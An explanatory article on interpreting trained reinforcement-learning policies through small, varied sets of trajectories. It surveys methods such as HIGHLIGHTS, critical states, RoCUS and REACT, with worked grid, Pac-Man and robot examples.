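# Interpreting learned policies from generated sets of behaviour trajectories

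## What a policy is and why one run shows little of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation and is usually a neural network. People mostly judge a policy by its score, or by watching the agent run from the place where its training began. A small family of methods instead puts the trained agent into many situations, including ones it rarely or never met in training, and shows a person a handful of complete runs that differ from one another. These runs are meant to help the viewer understand the policy better than ordinary runs do, but experiments are needed to test whether they succeed.

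### The vocabulary, on an 11 by 11 grid

We can introduce the terms with a toy problem that *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) uses to test its method for generating varied runs. An agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid whose outer ring is wall, leaving 81 open cells with no obstacles. It earns 50 points for reaching a target cell and loses 1 point for every step. A run ends when the agent reaches the target or after 100 steps.

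A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here the target and walls don't move, so the agent's position is enough to specify the state. An action is a single move. The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to one action, from stochastic policies, which assign probabilities to several actions.

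A run begins in an initial state. The policy produces an action, the environment produces a reward and a new state, and this repeats until the run ends. The complete sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and its total reward is its return. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which a reward k steps ahead counts only γᵏ times its value, for some γ below 1. The returns quoted for the grid are plain sums. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together form a Markov decision process.

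Altmann and colleagues trained their agent from one fixed initial state and stopped after 35,000 steps, when it had just begun to reach the target reliably. The trained agent then reached the target from that state in 16 steps, for a return of 50 − 16 = 34. An agent that never reaches the target gets −100.

### What the familiar run leaves out

A run of sixteen steps shows what the policy does in at most 17 of the 81 cells, counting the starting cell. The network also produces action probabilities for the remaining cells, at least 64 of them, but the recording doesn't show what they are. The agent may have visited some of those cells during training, or very few. Altmann and colleagues found that the agent stood still when started from certain cells in this grid. The return of 34 is accurate but does not reveal this behaviour, and choosing starting cells at random did not always reveal it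 either.

Recording more runs from the same starting point adds little. Suppose the policy gives its most likely action a probability of 0.99 at each of the 16 steps. Then about 85% of runs (0.99¹⁶) follow exactly the same path, and ten recordings will contain eight or nine copies of it on average. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a floor plan with four rooms. A well-trained agent that always starts in the top-left room may take a "nearly-deterministic" route to its goal. If that route never passes through the top-right room, no number of recordings will show how the agent behaves there, even though it might start in that room once deployed.

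There is a more exact way to describe the gap. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how the agent could come to be in them:

- On-policy states are those the agent meets, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from its usual start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach from the same start, though this one does not.
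- Unreachable states are valid situations that no policy can reach from that start, such as a room behind an unbroken wall.

An agent can walk anywhere in the open grid, so the 64 unvisited cells are all reachable but off-policy. Witty and colleagues call good performance on on-policy states "repetition" and rank it as the weakest form of generalisation. A researcher who tests an agent in the environment where it trained is measuring repetition.

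They show how easily a trained agent can fail with an example from Amidar, a video game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points for each piece of track it crosses for the first time. They started a trained agent from its normal position, but with one piece of track already filled in. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it, if anything, closer to finishing the level.

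Not every policy will be as brittle as that 2018 network, which was trained from a single deterministic start. Training from varied situations is a known way to improve generalisation. Altmann and colleagues deliberately avoided it and cut training short because they wanted a policy with visible faults for REACT to expose. Their grid example illustrates what a single run can hide, but it is poor evidence of how often runs hide something in more carefully trained agents.

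Researchers also disagree to some extent about which unfamiliar states are worth examining. Witty and colleagues consider unreachable states the most demanding test, since an agent with enough exploration could have visited every off-policy state in training and memorized the right action for each. Frost and colleagues exclude unreachable states because they expect them not to help people predict what the agent will do in use. They instead have a second policy steer the agent to new states through legal moves, then hand control back. The two positions suit different purposes. Unreachable states can help a researcher test whether a network has learned a general skill, but someone deciding whether to deploy the agent mostly cares about situations it could encounter.

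### Four kinds of material

Someone who sits down to "watch the agent" could be looking at any of the following.

- One training-start run, meaning a trajectory that begins where the agent began during training. In the grid this is the 16-step walk.
- Several random runs from the training start. Frost and colleagues describe looking at random runs as common practice.
- Clips selected from recorded runs. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested on a version of Pac-Man: it went through 50 simulated games and kept five short clips of moments where the choice of action mattered most.
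- Runs generated from new situations. Somebody changes the initial state and lets the policy carry on from there to the end. The new starts may be random, or a search may look for starts that lead to unlike behaviour, as REACT does.

The most important difference from generation here is that selection can only keep moments that occurred. If the agent stayed out of the top-right room in all 50 recordings, no clip will show it there. Generation can get the agent into that room, though it might never have gone there by itself. REACT also shows complete trajectories rather than clips. Altmann and colleagues object that a reel of clips combines sequences that may be unrelated.

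Studies differ in which of these materials they use as the baseline, and a claim that a varied set beats ordinary runs depends heavily on that choice. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), which extends the REACT work, uses three baselines.

| Study | Material on trial | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir | Clips that an algorithm selects for importance | The first clips of the recording; random clips |
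| Frost and colleagues | Ten runs from new but reachable states | Ten random runs from the training start region; ten runs from that region containing states where the policy strongly favours one action |
| Altmann and colleagues | Ten runs from starting cells that a search has found | The training start; random starting cells; starting cells that maximise the study's own evaluation score |

The word "random" also means something different in each study. Amir and Amir use random moments of ordinary play, and Frost and colleagues use random runs from the usual starting region. Altmann and colleagues use random starting places, which already give a fairly varied set. Beating this last baseline is much harder than beating the training start, because the two sets being compared have the same number of new situations and differ only in how those situations are chosen. A study that beats only the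 training start has shown that new starting places are useful, but not that an algorithm is needed to find them.

### Where the approach belongs

Saulières reviews over 250 papers on making learned policies understandable and sorts them by what they try to explain: the whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. A method that explains a single action might highlight the parts of the screen that led an agent to turn left. Explanations of one action are often called local, and explanations of the whole policy global.

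Explanations based on sets of trajectories are global, meaning that they address the whole policy. The survey's largest group of global works by far is the 88 papers on policies that a person can read directly, such as decision trees. Some researchers train such a policy from the outset, and others fit a readable copy to an opaque network. Only 13 papers summarise a policy through sequences of its behaviour, including HIGHLIGHTS, REACT and the study by Frost and colleagues.

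The approach is also post-hoc, meaning it works on a finished policy, however that policy was trained. It can be model-agnostic too, since REACT needs only the network's action probabilities. HIGHLIGHTS needs a little more, namely the agent's own estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Generating trajectories does require control over the environment, because someone must place the agent in a chosen cell, or get it there by other means, and then let it run. This is easy in a simulator but can be difficult or dangerous with a physical machine.

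### Why the set is small and varied

The grid is small enough that a viewer could do without a summary and watch the agent start from each of the 81 cells. This soon becomes impossible as problems get more realistic. For a simulated robot arm, Altmann and colleagues described the gripper's starting position with three 9-bit coordinates, which gives 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible starts.

Long recordings are a poor solution because, as Amir and Amir warn, viewers may give up early or stop paying attention and miss the important moments. Their example is a recording of a self-driving car, which could consist largely of an hour in traffic. They therefore fix the number of clips in advance to limit the viewer's time and effort. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly justifies summarising the behaviour of several agents at once on the grounds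 that long traces are a burden to review.

Altmann and colleagues also cite human fatigue, but they chose ten trajectories based on how their search performed. They tried populations of several sizes and found that larger ones kept more runs that added little variety, while ten did about as well or slightly better. That is a sensible reason to use ten in the search, but they did not measure how many runs a person can take in before judgement suffers.

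When the number of runs is fixed, every near-copy takes the place of a run that could have taught the viewer something. There are about 1.9 trillion ways to choose ten starting cells out of 81, and many of them are useless. For example, ten cells close to the target give ten short walks to it. Amir and Amir had this problem with HIGHLIGHTS, because the most important moments in a game can be similar, which makes the clips similar too. They made a second version of the algorithm that takes this similarity into account.

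Variety also matters because a policy covers every state and the set shows only a few, which leaves viewers to guess the rest. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) considers two accounts of how people might do this. They may infer the agent's goal and deduce its behaviour from it, or they may assume that it will act in a new state much as it did in similar ones. If the second account is right, a gap in the set is a serious problem because the viewer has no similar example to reason from.

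A varied set of runs can still leave out behaviour that matters. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that if two agents act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS counts as important, their summaries may look much the same even when one agent is far more capable overall. Similarly, a set can cover the whole grid but contain no example of the one situation in which a policy fails. So it matters whether the runs differ in the cells they pass through, the actions the agent takes or the returns it collects.

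Evidence on whether varied sets are useful comes from three kinds of work. Some researchers score the sets by computer, for instance by how much ground the trajectories cover or how widely their returns differ. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it involves no viewers, and Altmann and colleagues explicitly excluded usefulness to human judges from their 2024 study because they considered it too dependent on the task. Other researchers show people trajectories and ask them to predict what an agent will do or to pick the better of two agents. The most recent work concerns agents built on language models, whose trajectories are long transcripts of messages and tool use. The problem of having too much to read is worst with these transcripts.

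## How other methods choose what to show

A program that selects clips must decide which few of many thousands of recorded moments to keep. Most such programs use the agent's action values. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Many training algorithms learn these values anyway. Amir and Amir use them in HIGHLIGHTS to define the importance of a state:

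I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Importance is the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. It is low at most turns in a city, because a driver who misses one can usually take the next and arrive at about the same time. It is high at a motorway exit, where a miss can cause a long delay.

### Cutting clips around important states

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays, storing only a short list of the best clips so far. At each step, the program computes the importance of the current state and adds the state to the list if there is room. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important entry if it scores higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so each clip also includes the states before and after the important one. In the Pac-Man test, the summary had five clips of 40 states each, with 29 states before the important state and ten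 after it.

The program also skips about 50 states after each addition to keep clips from overlapping. As a result, if it adds a fairly important state and a far more important one follows twenty steps later, it skips the later one, and the clip ends too early to show it.

To see how the list fills up, suppose it has room for two clips and Pac-Man meets three states in the order below. The numbers are invented. A power pellet briefly lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for extra points.

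| State | Values of the four moves | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ghost is next to Pac-Man | 90, 85, 85, 10 | 80 | 22.5 | 5 |
| 2. A power pellet is within reach | 120, 75, 75, 70 | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| 3. A ghost is next to Pac-Man in the same corridor | 95, 90, 90, 5 | 90 | 25 | 5 |

HIGHLIGHTS scores states by the best-minus-worst column. States 1 and 2 fill the two places first. State 3 scores 90, higher than state 2's 50, so it replaces state 2, the power pellet. The viewer then sees two clips of almost the same escape.

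In the variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a new state can replace only the entry on the list that is most similar to it. State 3 is most similar to state 1 and replaces it, because state 3 scores 90 and state 1 scores 80. The summary then contains one escape from a ghost and one power pellet. To measure similarity, Amir and Amir suggest describing each state by a list of numbers and taking the straight-line distance between the lists.

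The variant reduces repetition but cannot rule it out. If the two ghost states had come first and filled both places, the power pellet, with a score of 50, would have been left out. This is because the rule compares a new state's score with that of the most similar state on the list, even if the two are not very similar.

The other two columns show how much the formula matters. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) worked with an Atari version of Pac-Man that has nine actions, some of them redundant because the game converts a diagonal move into a move to one side. Agents often ignore the redundant actions completely, and the values of these actions always stay low, so the gap between the best and worst actions is not very informative. They used the gap between the best and second-best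 actions instead. In the example, this makes the power pellet by far the most important state, because Pac-Man has three nearly equal ways to run from a ghost, which makes the gap there small. A researcher could reasonably want to measure how bad the worst mistake would be, using best minus worst, or how much depends on choosing well among sensible moves, using best minus second best.

Amir and Amir foresaw this problem with large numbers of actions. They also raised the more serious problem that the action values are the agent's own estimates. A poorly trained agent may assign nearly equal values to all its moves in a situation that any human player would recognise as dangerous, and HIGHLIGHTS then leaves out the clip of that situation. They suggest averaging importance over several agents. In their experiments, people picked the better player more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random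 clips, but mistaken values could still hide weaknesses that a viewer needs to see.

### Showing viewers what the policy treats as critical

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show people the states that a policy treats as critical, meaning those where it matters a great deal which action the agent takes. Viewers can then compare these with their own judgement. If a self-driving car's policy treats stopping at an empty crosswalk as critical, a passenger may conclude that the policy has learned something wrong about driving.

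Their paper gives two definitions. The simpler one uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A state counts as critical when the entropy of the policy's action probabilities falls below a threshold t. With four equally likely actions, the entropy is about 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17.

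Low entropy is a useful sign of a critical state only if the policy acts randomly when the choice of action doesn't matter. A policy trained purely for return may be almost deterministic everywhere, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used Soft Actor-Critic, a training algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for randomness, so that it gives up the bonus only where a particular action gains it more. Even so, they found entropy less reliable than action values, because a policy can earn the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

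Their preferred definition is that the value of the best action must exceed the average value of all actions by more than t:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of actions. The average represents what would happen if the agent acted at random for one step, so a single terrible action has less influence than in HIGHLIGHTS. In the example above, the power pellet also scores highest on this measure.

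Critical states can resemble each other, just as important states can. To limit repetition, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of a policy in a highway-driving simulator, kept the most critical 10%, and clustered these 1,000 states into ten groups by their activations in the network's last hidden layer. The viewer saw how the policy acted in the most critical state of each group. Unlike the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rule, this procedure shows one state from every group, so a more critical state of another kind cannot displace a distinctive one. However, the groups depend on the network's activations, and a person might have grouped the states differently.

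The driving study used two policies, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their crash rates were similar, at about once in 700 steps for the better policy and once in 640 for the weaker one. Sixty participants saw either the critical states, a one-minute recording or randomly chosen states. Those who saw critical states said they would take control from the weaker policy significantly more often, while the other two groups showed no such difference. The critical-states group also tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but that difference was not statistically significant.

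This is encouraging evidence that a chosen set is better than a plain recording. However, the set of critical states was more critical and more varied than the random states, so we cannot tell from the study how much the clustering contributed.

People also noticed some faults more easily than others. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, Huang and colleagues built sets of critical states by hand, most with one deliberate fault, and divided 72 participants among six conditions. Participants trusted the policy much less after seeing it take a wrong action. Their ratings hardly changed when a critical state was missing, even though its absence implied that the paddle would miss balls coming from above. Viewers have to know the task well to notice that something is missing, and Huang and colleagues describe this as the main drawback of their approach.

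### Other reasons to keep a moment

A moment can be informative even when little depends on it. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) analyse an agent's history of interaction with its environment to find how often it meets a state, how certain it is about what to do there, how the value of its situation changes between successive states, and which sequences of states lead it to its goals. They call the notable situations they find this way "interestingness elements".

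The program mostly records counts: n(s), the number of visits to state s; n(s, a), the number of times the agent took action a there; and n(s, a, s′), the number of times this led to state s′. Dividing n(s, a, s′) by n(s, a) estimates the probability that the action leads to s′. For instance, if an agent moved left 40 times from one state and reached the same next state 30 of those times, the estimate is 0.75. The program also uses action values. It then cuts video clips around the moments it has found, much as HIGHLIGHTS does.

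Clips chosen by importance alone can give a one-sided impression, and using several measures guards against this. In a user study, Sequeira and Gervasio found that showing only good or only bad moments led viewers to expect the wrong level of performance. Showing clips of both frequently and rarely visited states gave viewers a better sense of the agent's general ability. Amir and Amir similarly thought that viewers of their own summaries might give too much weight to one striking event unless the summary also conveyed how often such events occur.

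### What recordings cannot supply

HIGHLIGHTS, critical states and interestingness elements all select from recordings, so they cannot show a situation the agent never met. HIGHLIGHTS scores only the states that come up in play, though its importance score could also be computed for others, since a network that estimates action values outputs a number for any state.

Recording more games makes it more likely that rare situations are captured. If a situation comes up in one game out of 1,000, then 50 games have about a 5% chance of containing it, while 2,000 games have about an 86% chance. Septon and colleagues recorded 2,000 runs of each agent in a driving game and 1,000 in Pac-Man. Randomness built into a game also adds some variety without extra effort. In the Pac-Man version that Amir and Amir used, ghosts chase the player 80% of the time and otherwise move at random, so games can differ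 from one another.

Situations that cannot occur in the recorded games call for generation, in which somebody changes the situation and runs the policy again.

### Sampling situations that produce a named behaviour

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, do this for robot controllers. A controller is anything that decides how a robot moves, so the term covers learned policies as well as hand-designed planners. The user names a behaviour, such as jerky motion, and the program looks for situations in which the controller shows it. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a problem of Bayesian inference, which has three parts here:

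- The prior is a distribution p(t) over tasks. A task t is one complete situation, for example a layout of obstacles or the place that a robot arm has to reach. The user chooses p(t) to reflect how often each task will come up in use.
- Running the controller on a task gives a trajectory τ. A behaviour function b(τ, t) then reduces the trajectory to one number, such as its average jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) or its average distance from the nearest obstacle.
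- The evidence is that this number has the value the user is interested in. The result, called the posterior, is a distribution over tasks that are likely to occur and also produce the behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues admit that they use these Bayesian terms "quite liberally". They use the mathematics to balance how common a task is against how clearly it brings out the behaviour, not to infer the cause of a jerky run that someone has observed.

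RoCUS has two modes. In matching mode, the user gives a target value b*. One of the paper's examples is to find road conditions that lead to a commute of an hour. An exact match would cause trouble, because hardly any simulated commute takes exactly 60 minutes and the search would have almost nothing to guide it. RoCUS therefore allows some tolerance, using a bell curve of width σ around the target:

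p(t, τ | b̂ = b*) ∝ N(b*; b(τ, t), σ²) · p(τ | t) · p(t)

b̂ is the behaviour value with this tolerance added. The factor N(…) is largest when the trajectory hits the target and shrinks smoothly with distance from it. The other two factors are the probability of the trajectory given the task and the probability of the task.

The user sets α, a number between 0 and 1, and the program finds the σ for which a share α of ordinary runs falls within √3·σ of the target. The user doesn't set σ directly because a sensible width depends on the units. (The √3 appears because a flat distribution with standard deviation σ extends that far on either side of its centre.) Suppose the target is a 60-minute commute and 10% of simulated commutes take between 55 and 65 minutes. With α = 0.1, √3·σ must be 5 minutes, so σ is about 2.9 minutes. A 57-minute commute then gets 58% of the weight of a 60-minute one,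 and a 70-minute commute gets about 0.25%. The program is roughly concentrating on the tenth of all runs closest to the target. A larger α gives samples that look more like ordinary tasks but are less pure examples of the behaviour.

Maximal mode is for users who want as much of a behaviour as possible, such as the most jerky motion, and have no particular value in mind. The program first expresses each behaviour value as b₀, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. It then squeezes b₀ into the range from 0 to 1:

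β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀))

An average run has β = 0.5. A run two standard deviations above the average has β = 0.88, and one four above has β = 0.98. The target is β = 1, again with a tolerance that depends on α. Because the scale flattens at the top, an extremely jerky run has only a small advantage over a very jerky one. To look for the smallest values, the user reverses the sign of b.

Neither formula provides a direct way to draw tasks from the posterior. RoCUS uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method that wanders through the possible tasks and spends more time where the posterior is high. For a controller without randomness, it proceeds as follows:

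1. Run the controller on many ordinary tasks to learn how the behaviour value is distributed, then compute σ from α.
2. Start from a random task t. Run the controller on it and compute its score p, which is the likelihood of the target behaviour times the prior probability of the task.
3. Propose a new task by changing the current one slightly, for instance by nudging each obstacle a random distance.
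4. Run the controller on the new task and compute its score p_new in the same way.
5. Compute the acceptance ratio a = (p_new · p_rev) / (p · p_for). Here p_for is the probability of proposing the new task from the old one, and p_rev is the probability of proposing the reverse change.
6. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below a, move to the new task. Otherwise stay at the current task and record it once more.
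7. Repeat from step 3. At the end, discard the early samples, which still depend on the arbitrary starting task.

If the sampler is as likely to propose a change as its reverse, it always accepts a new task with twice the current task's score, and accepts one with half the score half the time. Occasionally accepting a lower score allows it to leave one group of suitable tasks and find another. If the controller makes random choices, the sampler varies the random numbers behind them together with the task. Zhou and colleagues collected 10,000 samples in each search and discarded the first 5,000. A search usually took one to three hours on an ordinary computer.

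### What the sampler revealed about two robots

The simpler demonstration uses a robot that crosses a square arena from the lower left corner to the upper right, around obstacles that the program forms from 15 random points. Zhou and colleagues compared three controllers:

- A rapidly-exploring random tree, a planner that grows a branching network of possible paths until one of them reaches the goal.
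- A dynamical-system controller, which pulls the robot straight towards the goal and bends the pull around obstacles.
- A neural network trained by imitation learning, meaning that it learned to copy example paths. The examples came from the random-tree planner, after a smoothing step.

RoCUS searched for layouts in which the robot stays close to the straight line between the corners, with a target deviation of zero. For the random tree, the average deviation fell from 0.470 on ordinary tasks to 0.162 on the sampled ones. It fell from 0.256 to 0.084 for the dynamical system, but only from 0.378 to 0.301 for the imitation learner. On average, the imitation learner strayed further from the line on the sampled tasks than the dynamical system did on ordinary ones.

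The layouts were more informative than the averages. For the random tree, the obstacles left a diagonal corridor open and the paths were roughly symmetrical about it, as one would expect from a planner that tries straight connections first. The dynamical system also produced a corridor, but with extra obstacles near its two ends. This reflects a known flaw in such controllers, which keep steering around an obstacle after passing it, so well-placed obstacles can hold the robot on the line.

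The imitation learner mostly went to the left. Restarting the sampler many times gave the same pattern, so an unlucky set of samples probably doesn't explain it. Nothing in the network's design favours one side, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the preference to chance in the training data or the training process. The learner also passed very close to obstacles. The researchers traced this to the smoothing step, which had pulled the example paths tight around every corner. Either tendency could matter on a real robot whose movements are slightly imprecise, but a success rate would not show them.

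The other demonstration uses a simulated seven-joint robot arm mounted at the side of a table. The arm has to reach a random point under either side of a T-shaped divider on the table. When Zhou and colleagues looked for runs in which the hand travels as little as possible, the random-tree planner's short runs clustered on the left. The planner works with joint angles, and it can go straight from the starting angles to the final ones for some points on the left, but every point on the right requires at least one detour. A policy trained by reinforcement learning found efficient movements for both sides.

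The dynamical-system controller often failed to reach its target. Its mathematical guarantee of reaching the target covers only the position of the hand, and other parts of the arm could catch on the divider. To understand the failures, Zhou and colleagues sampled the targets that the hand finished closest to, and all of them were on the left. They then changed the controller to keep the hand further from the divider, which also moved the rest of the arm away. When they repeated the search, the sampled targets lay on both sides, and they report that performance improved greatly.

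This last case is the best evidence that the method can be useful, because it led to a repair whose effect could be checked. However, the repair may not have required RoCUS. The targets were spread over both sides of the table, so counting successes on each side would probably have exposed the same imbalance, if someone had thought to do it. The researchers also interpreted the samples themselves, and they understood the controllers very well. A less expert viewer might not have connected a cluster of obstacles with a fault in the steering rule.

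### Likely situations or extreme ones

A simpler way to find jerky motion is to run the controller on many random tasks and keep the worst few. Zhou and colleagues argue against this with the example of a self-driving car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. If the car will only drive in New York City, knowing this is of little use to its testers. They would learn more from a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps towards the car, because that will happen often.

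To see how RoCUS weighs the two cases, suppose a farm animal appears on one trip in 10,000 and a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 100. The farm animal produces a stronger swerve, so say its likelihood is 1 and the pedestrian's is 0.2. Multiplying each case's frequency by its likelihood gives 0.0001 for the farm animal and 0.002 for the pedestrian, so the samples will contain about twenty pedestrians for every farm animal.

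They also object that when only the worst few runs are kept, their variety depends on how many runs were made. A small number may include no farm animals, while a very large number yields only farm animals and leaves out pedestrians, even though pedestrians also make the car swerve. Zhou and colleagues observed the same pattern in the arena. Keeping the straightest runs from a small number did not reveal the diagonal corridor. With a large number, the straightest runs came from layouts where the corridor was completely open, without the telltale obstacles at its ends.

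The argument about variety is convincing, and it applies to any method that ranks runs by a single score. The argument about likelihood depends on what the tester is afraid of, because weighting by probability alone ignores how bad an outcome is. A swerve that happens once in 10,000 trips could kill someone, and a company with a million cars would encounter it every day. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the user choose the prior. They recommend thinking about it carefully because a controller may behave unpredictably when it is used somewhere different from where it was developed. But the user must already suspect that farm animals are worth including in the prior.

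The RoCUS experiments provide little evidence on whether likely situations teach viewers more, because both used uniform priors, so every position in the permitted area was equally probable. One kind of layout was more likely than another only in the sense that more of the random draws produced it. The experiments do support the claim that RoCUS preserves variety better than a ranking does. Testing the claim about likely situations would require a realistic prior and a measure of what viewers learned.

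Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, which produces a summary, RoCUS produces thousands of samples. Zhou and colleagues overlaid these in one picture and combined them into maps of where obstacles tend to be. This works for a flat arena, where a person can take in hundreds of paths at a glance. For a task that people have to watch as video, someone would still need to pick a few runs. The user must also name a behaviour in advance, so a fault that nobody thought to measure can go unnoticed.

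### Invented states and uniform grids

Other methods construct the state itself. Rupprecht and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a generative model, a neural network that produces new states. They leave the trained agent unchanged and search the model's output for states in which the agent behaves in a way the user has specified. For example, the user might want states in which the agent is very uncertain about what to do, or in which none of its options looks good. Saulières groups this method with critical states, and the two have a similar aim. Unlike Huang and colleagues, who look for critical moments in a recording, Rupprecht and colleagues can create moments that no recording contains.

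This freedom makes the results harder to interpret. A generative model restricts the search to the kinds of states it can produce, but a state can look plausible and still be unreachable. The exploratory policy of Frost and colleagues avoids this problem. The search also returns single states, so to see what happens next, a viewer has to run the policy from that state, if the simulator allows it.

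When a state consists of only a few numbers, one can start the agent at regular intervals throughout the whole state space, without a search. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, did this for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, sometimes by first rolling back up the opposite slope. The car's state is fully described by its position and velocity, so they chose 100 starting states from a uniform grid over these two numbers and ran the trained policy from each until the car reached the top.

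They then had 100 runs and needed a way to reduce them to a few kinds of behaviour:

1. For every step of every run, they recorded the activations of the 64 units in the network's second-to-last layer.
2. They compressed each set of 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together and dissimilar ones apart.
3. They applied TRACLUS, an algorithm that cuts each trajectory wherever its direction changes sharply and then groups similar pieces, whichever run they come from.

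Remman and Lekkas got 42 groups with the compression and 17 without it. They consider the finer grouping better because several of the 17 groups mixed different behaviours, such as speeding up to the right and braking to the left.

The groups led Remman and Lekkas to a region where the car has barely enough energy to reach the top directly. From one starting state there, the car accelerated towards the goal under the policy, fell short and had to go back. Forcing it to accelerate left for the first step raised the return from 17 to 22. From another state, forcing it to accelerate right for three steps raised the return from 37 to 41. Since the car loses one point per step, these changes saved five and four steps respectively. The gains are modest, apply to two particular starting states, and came from overriding the policy's first moves without retraining it. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge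 that someone who knew Mountain Car could have found the same faults without clustering.

A grid requires no assumption about which behaviour is interesting, but it becomes impractical when a state takes more than a few numbers to describe. It may also include combinations of values that never arise in normal driving, such as a car at the far left edge moving away from it at full speed, when it would normally have stopped there.

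Another family of methods chooses examples using a model of how the viewer will generalise from them, but the methods compared below have no such model.

| Method | What it needs | What it optimises | Are its situations reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir) | Simulated games; the agent's action values | The gap between the best and worst actions | Yes, the agent reached them in play |
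| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (Amir and Amir) | The same, plus a measure of similarity between states | The same gap, but each new state competes only with the most similar clip | Yes, the agent reached them in play |
| Critical states (Huang and colleagues) | Recorded steps; action probabilities or action values; hidden-layer activations for grouping | Low entropy, or a large gap between the best action and the average, with one state per group | Yes, the agent reached them in play |
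| Interestingness elements (Sequeira and Gervasio) | Counts of visits, actions and outcomes; action values | Several measures, including frequency and certainty | Yes, the agent met them during the recorded history |
| RoCUS (Zhou and colleagues) | A way to run the controller on chosen tasks; a task distribution; a named behaviour | The probability of the task times how well the run shows the behaviour | Yes, if the distribution contains only tasks that can occur |
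| Generated states (Rupprecht and colleagues) | A trained agent; a generative model of states; a specified behaviour | How strongly the agent shows the behaviour in the generated state | Not guaranteed |
| Grid and clustering (Remman and Lekkas) | A simulator that can start anywhere; hidden-layer activations | Even coverage of starting states, then similarity within each group | Not guaranteed |

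## How REACT searches for starting states that produce varied behaviour

REACT searches for a small group of starting states from which the policy's runs differ from one another. Unlike RoCUS, it does not require the user to name a behaviour in advance. It also works when a state takes more than a few numbers to describe, where a uniform grid of starting states does not.

REACT searches for starting states with an evolutionary algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate states and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It makes new candidates by combining and altering the old ones, and discards those with the lowest scores. Researchers usually use such algorithms to find the single best candidate, but REACT returns the whole final population because the viewer will watch the run from each state.

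### Writing a starting cell as bits

REACT stores each starting state as a string of binary digits, or bits, which are easy to recombine. In the grid problem, where the agent can start in any of 9 × 9 open cells, the string has six bits for the row and six for the column. To get a row from its six bits, the program reads them as a whole number n between 0 and 63 and computes

row = ⌊9n / 64⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and the rows run from 0 to 8. The bits 101101, for example, stand for 45. Since 9 × 45 / 64 is 6.33, the agent starts in row 6.

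Four bits are enough to number nine rows, but they give 16 codes, so some rows would get two codes and others one. A random string would then be twice as likely to pick a row with two codes. With six bits, one row gets eight codes and the rest get seven, a ratio of 1.14. Altmann and colleagues consider a ratio below 1.25 acceptable, so they use six bits. For a continuous quantity, such as the position of a robot's gripper, the program spaces the codes evenly between the lowest and highest values without rounding, so more bits only make the steps finer.

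### One generation of the search

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw ten starting states at random, ignoring any from which no run is possible. Run the policy from each one and record the trajectory.
2. Score each trajectory by how much it differs from those already recorded.
3. Choose pairs of parents by tournament, which means drawing a few candidates at random and taking the fittest. Cut both parents' bit strings at the same place and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. This step is called crossover.
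4. Copy some randomly chosen members of the population and flip one random bit in each copy. This step is called mutation. The originals stay in the population.
5. Run the policy from every new starting state and score the trajectories.
6. Put old and new candidates together, keep the ten with the highest fitness, and delete the others with their trajectories.
7. Repeat from step 3 until 40 generations have passed.

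If the cut in step 3 falls between the row bits and the column bits, the child starts in one parent's row and the other parent's column. The effect of a mutation depends on which bit flips. Flipping the first bit of 101101 moves the agent from row 6 to row 1, while flipping the last bit leaves it in row 6. Across all codes, about 35% of single-bit flips leave the agent in the same cell. These mutations are mostly wasted, because a nearly deterministic policy will repeat the parent's run.

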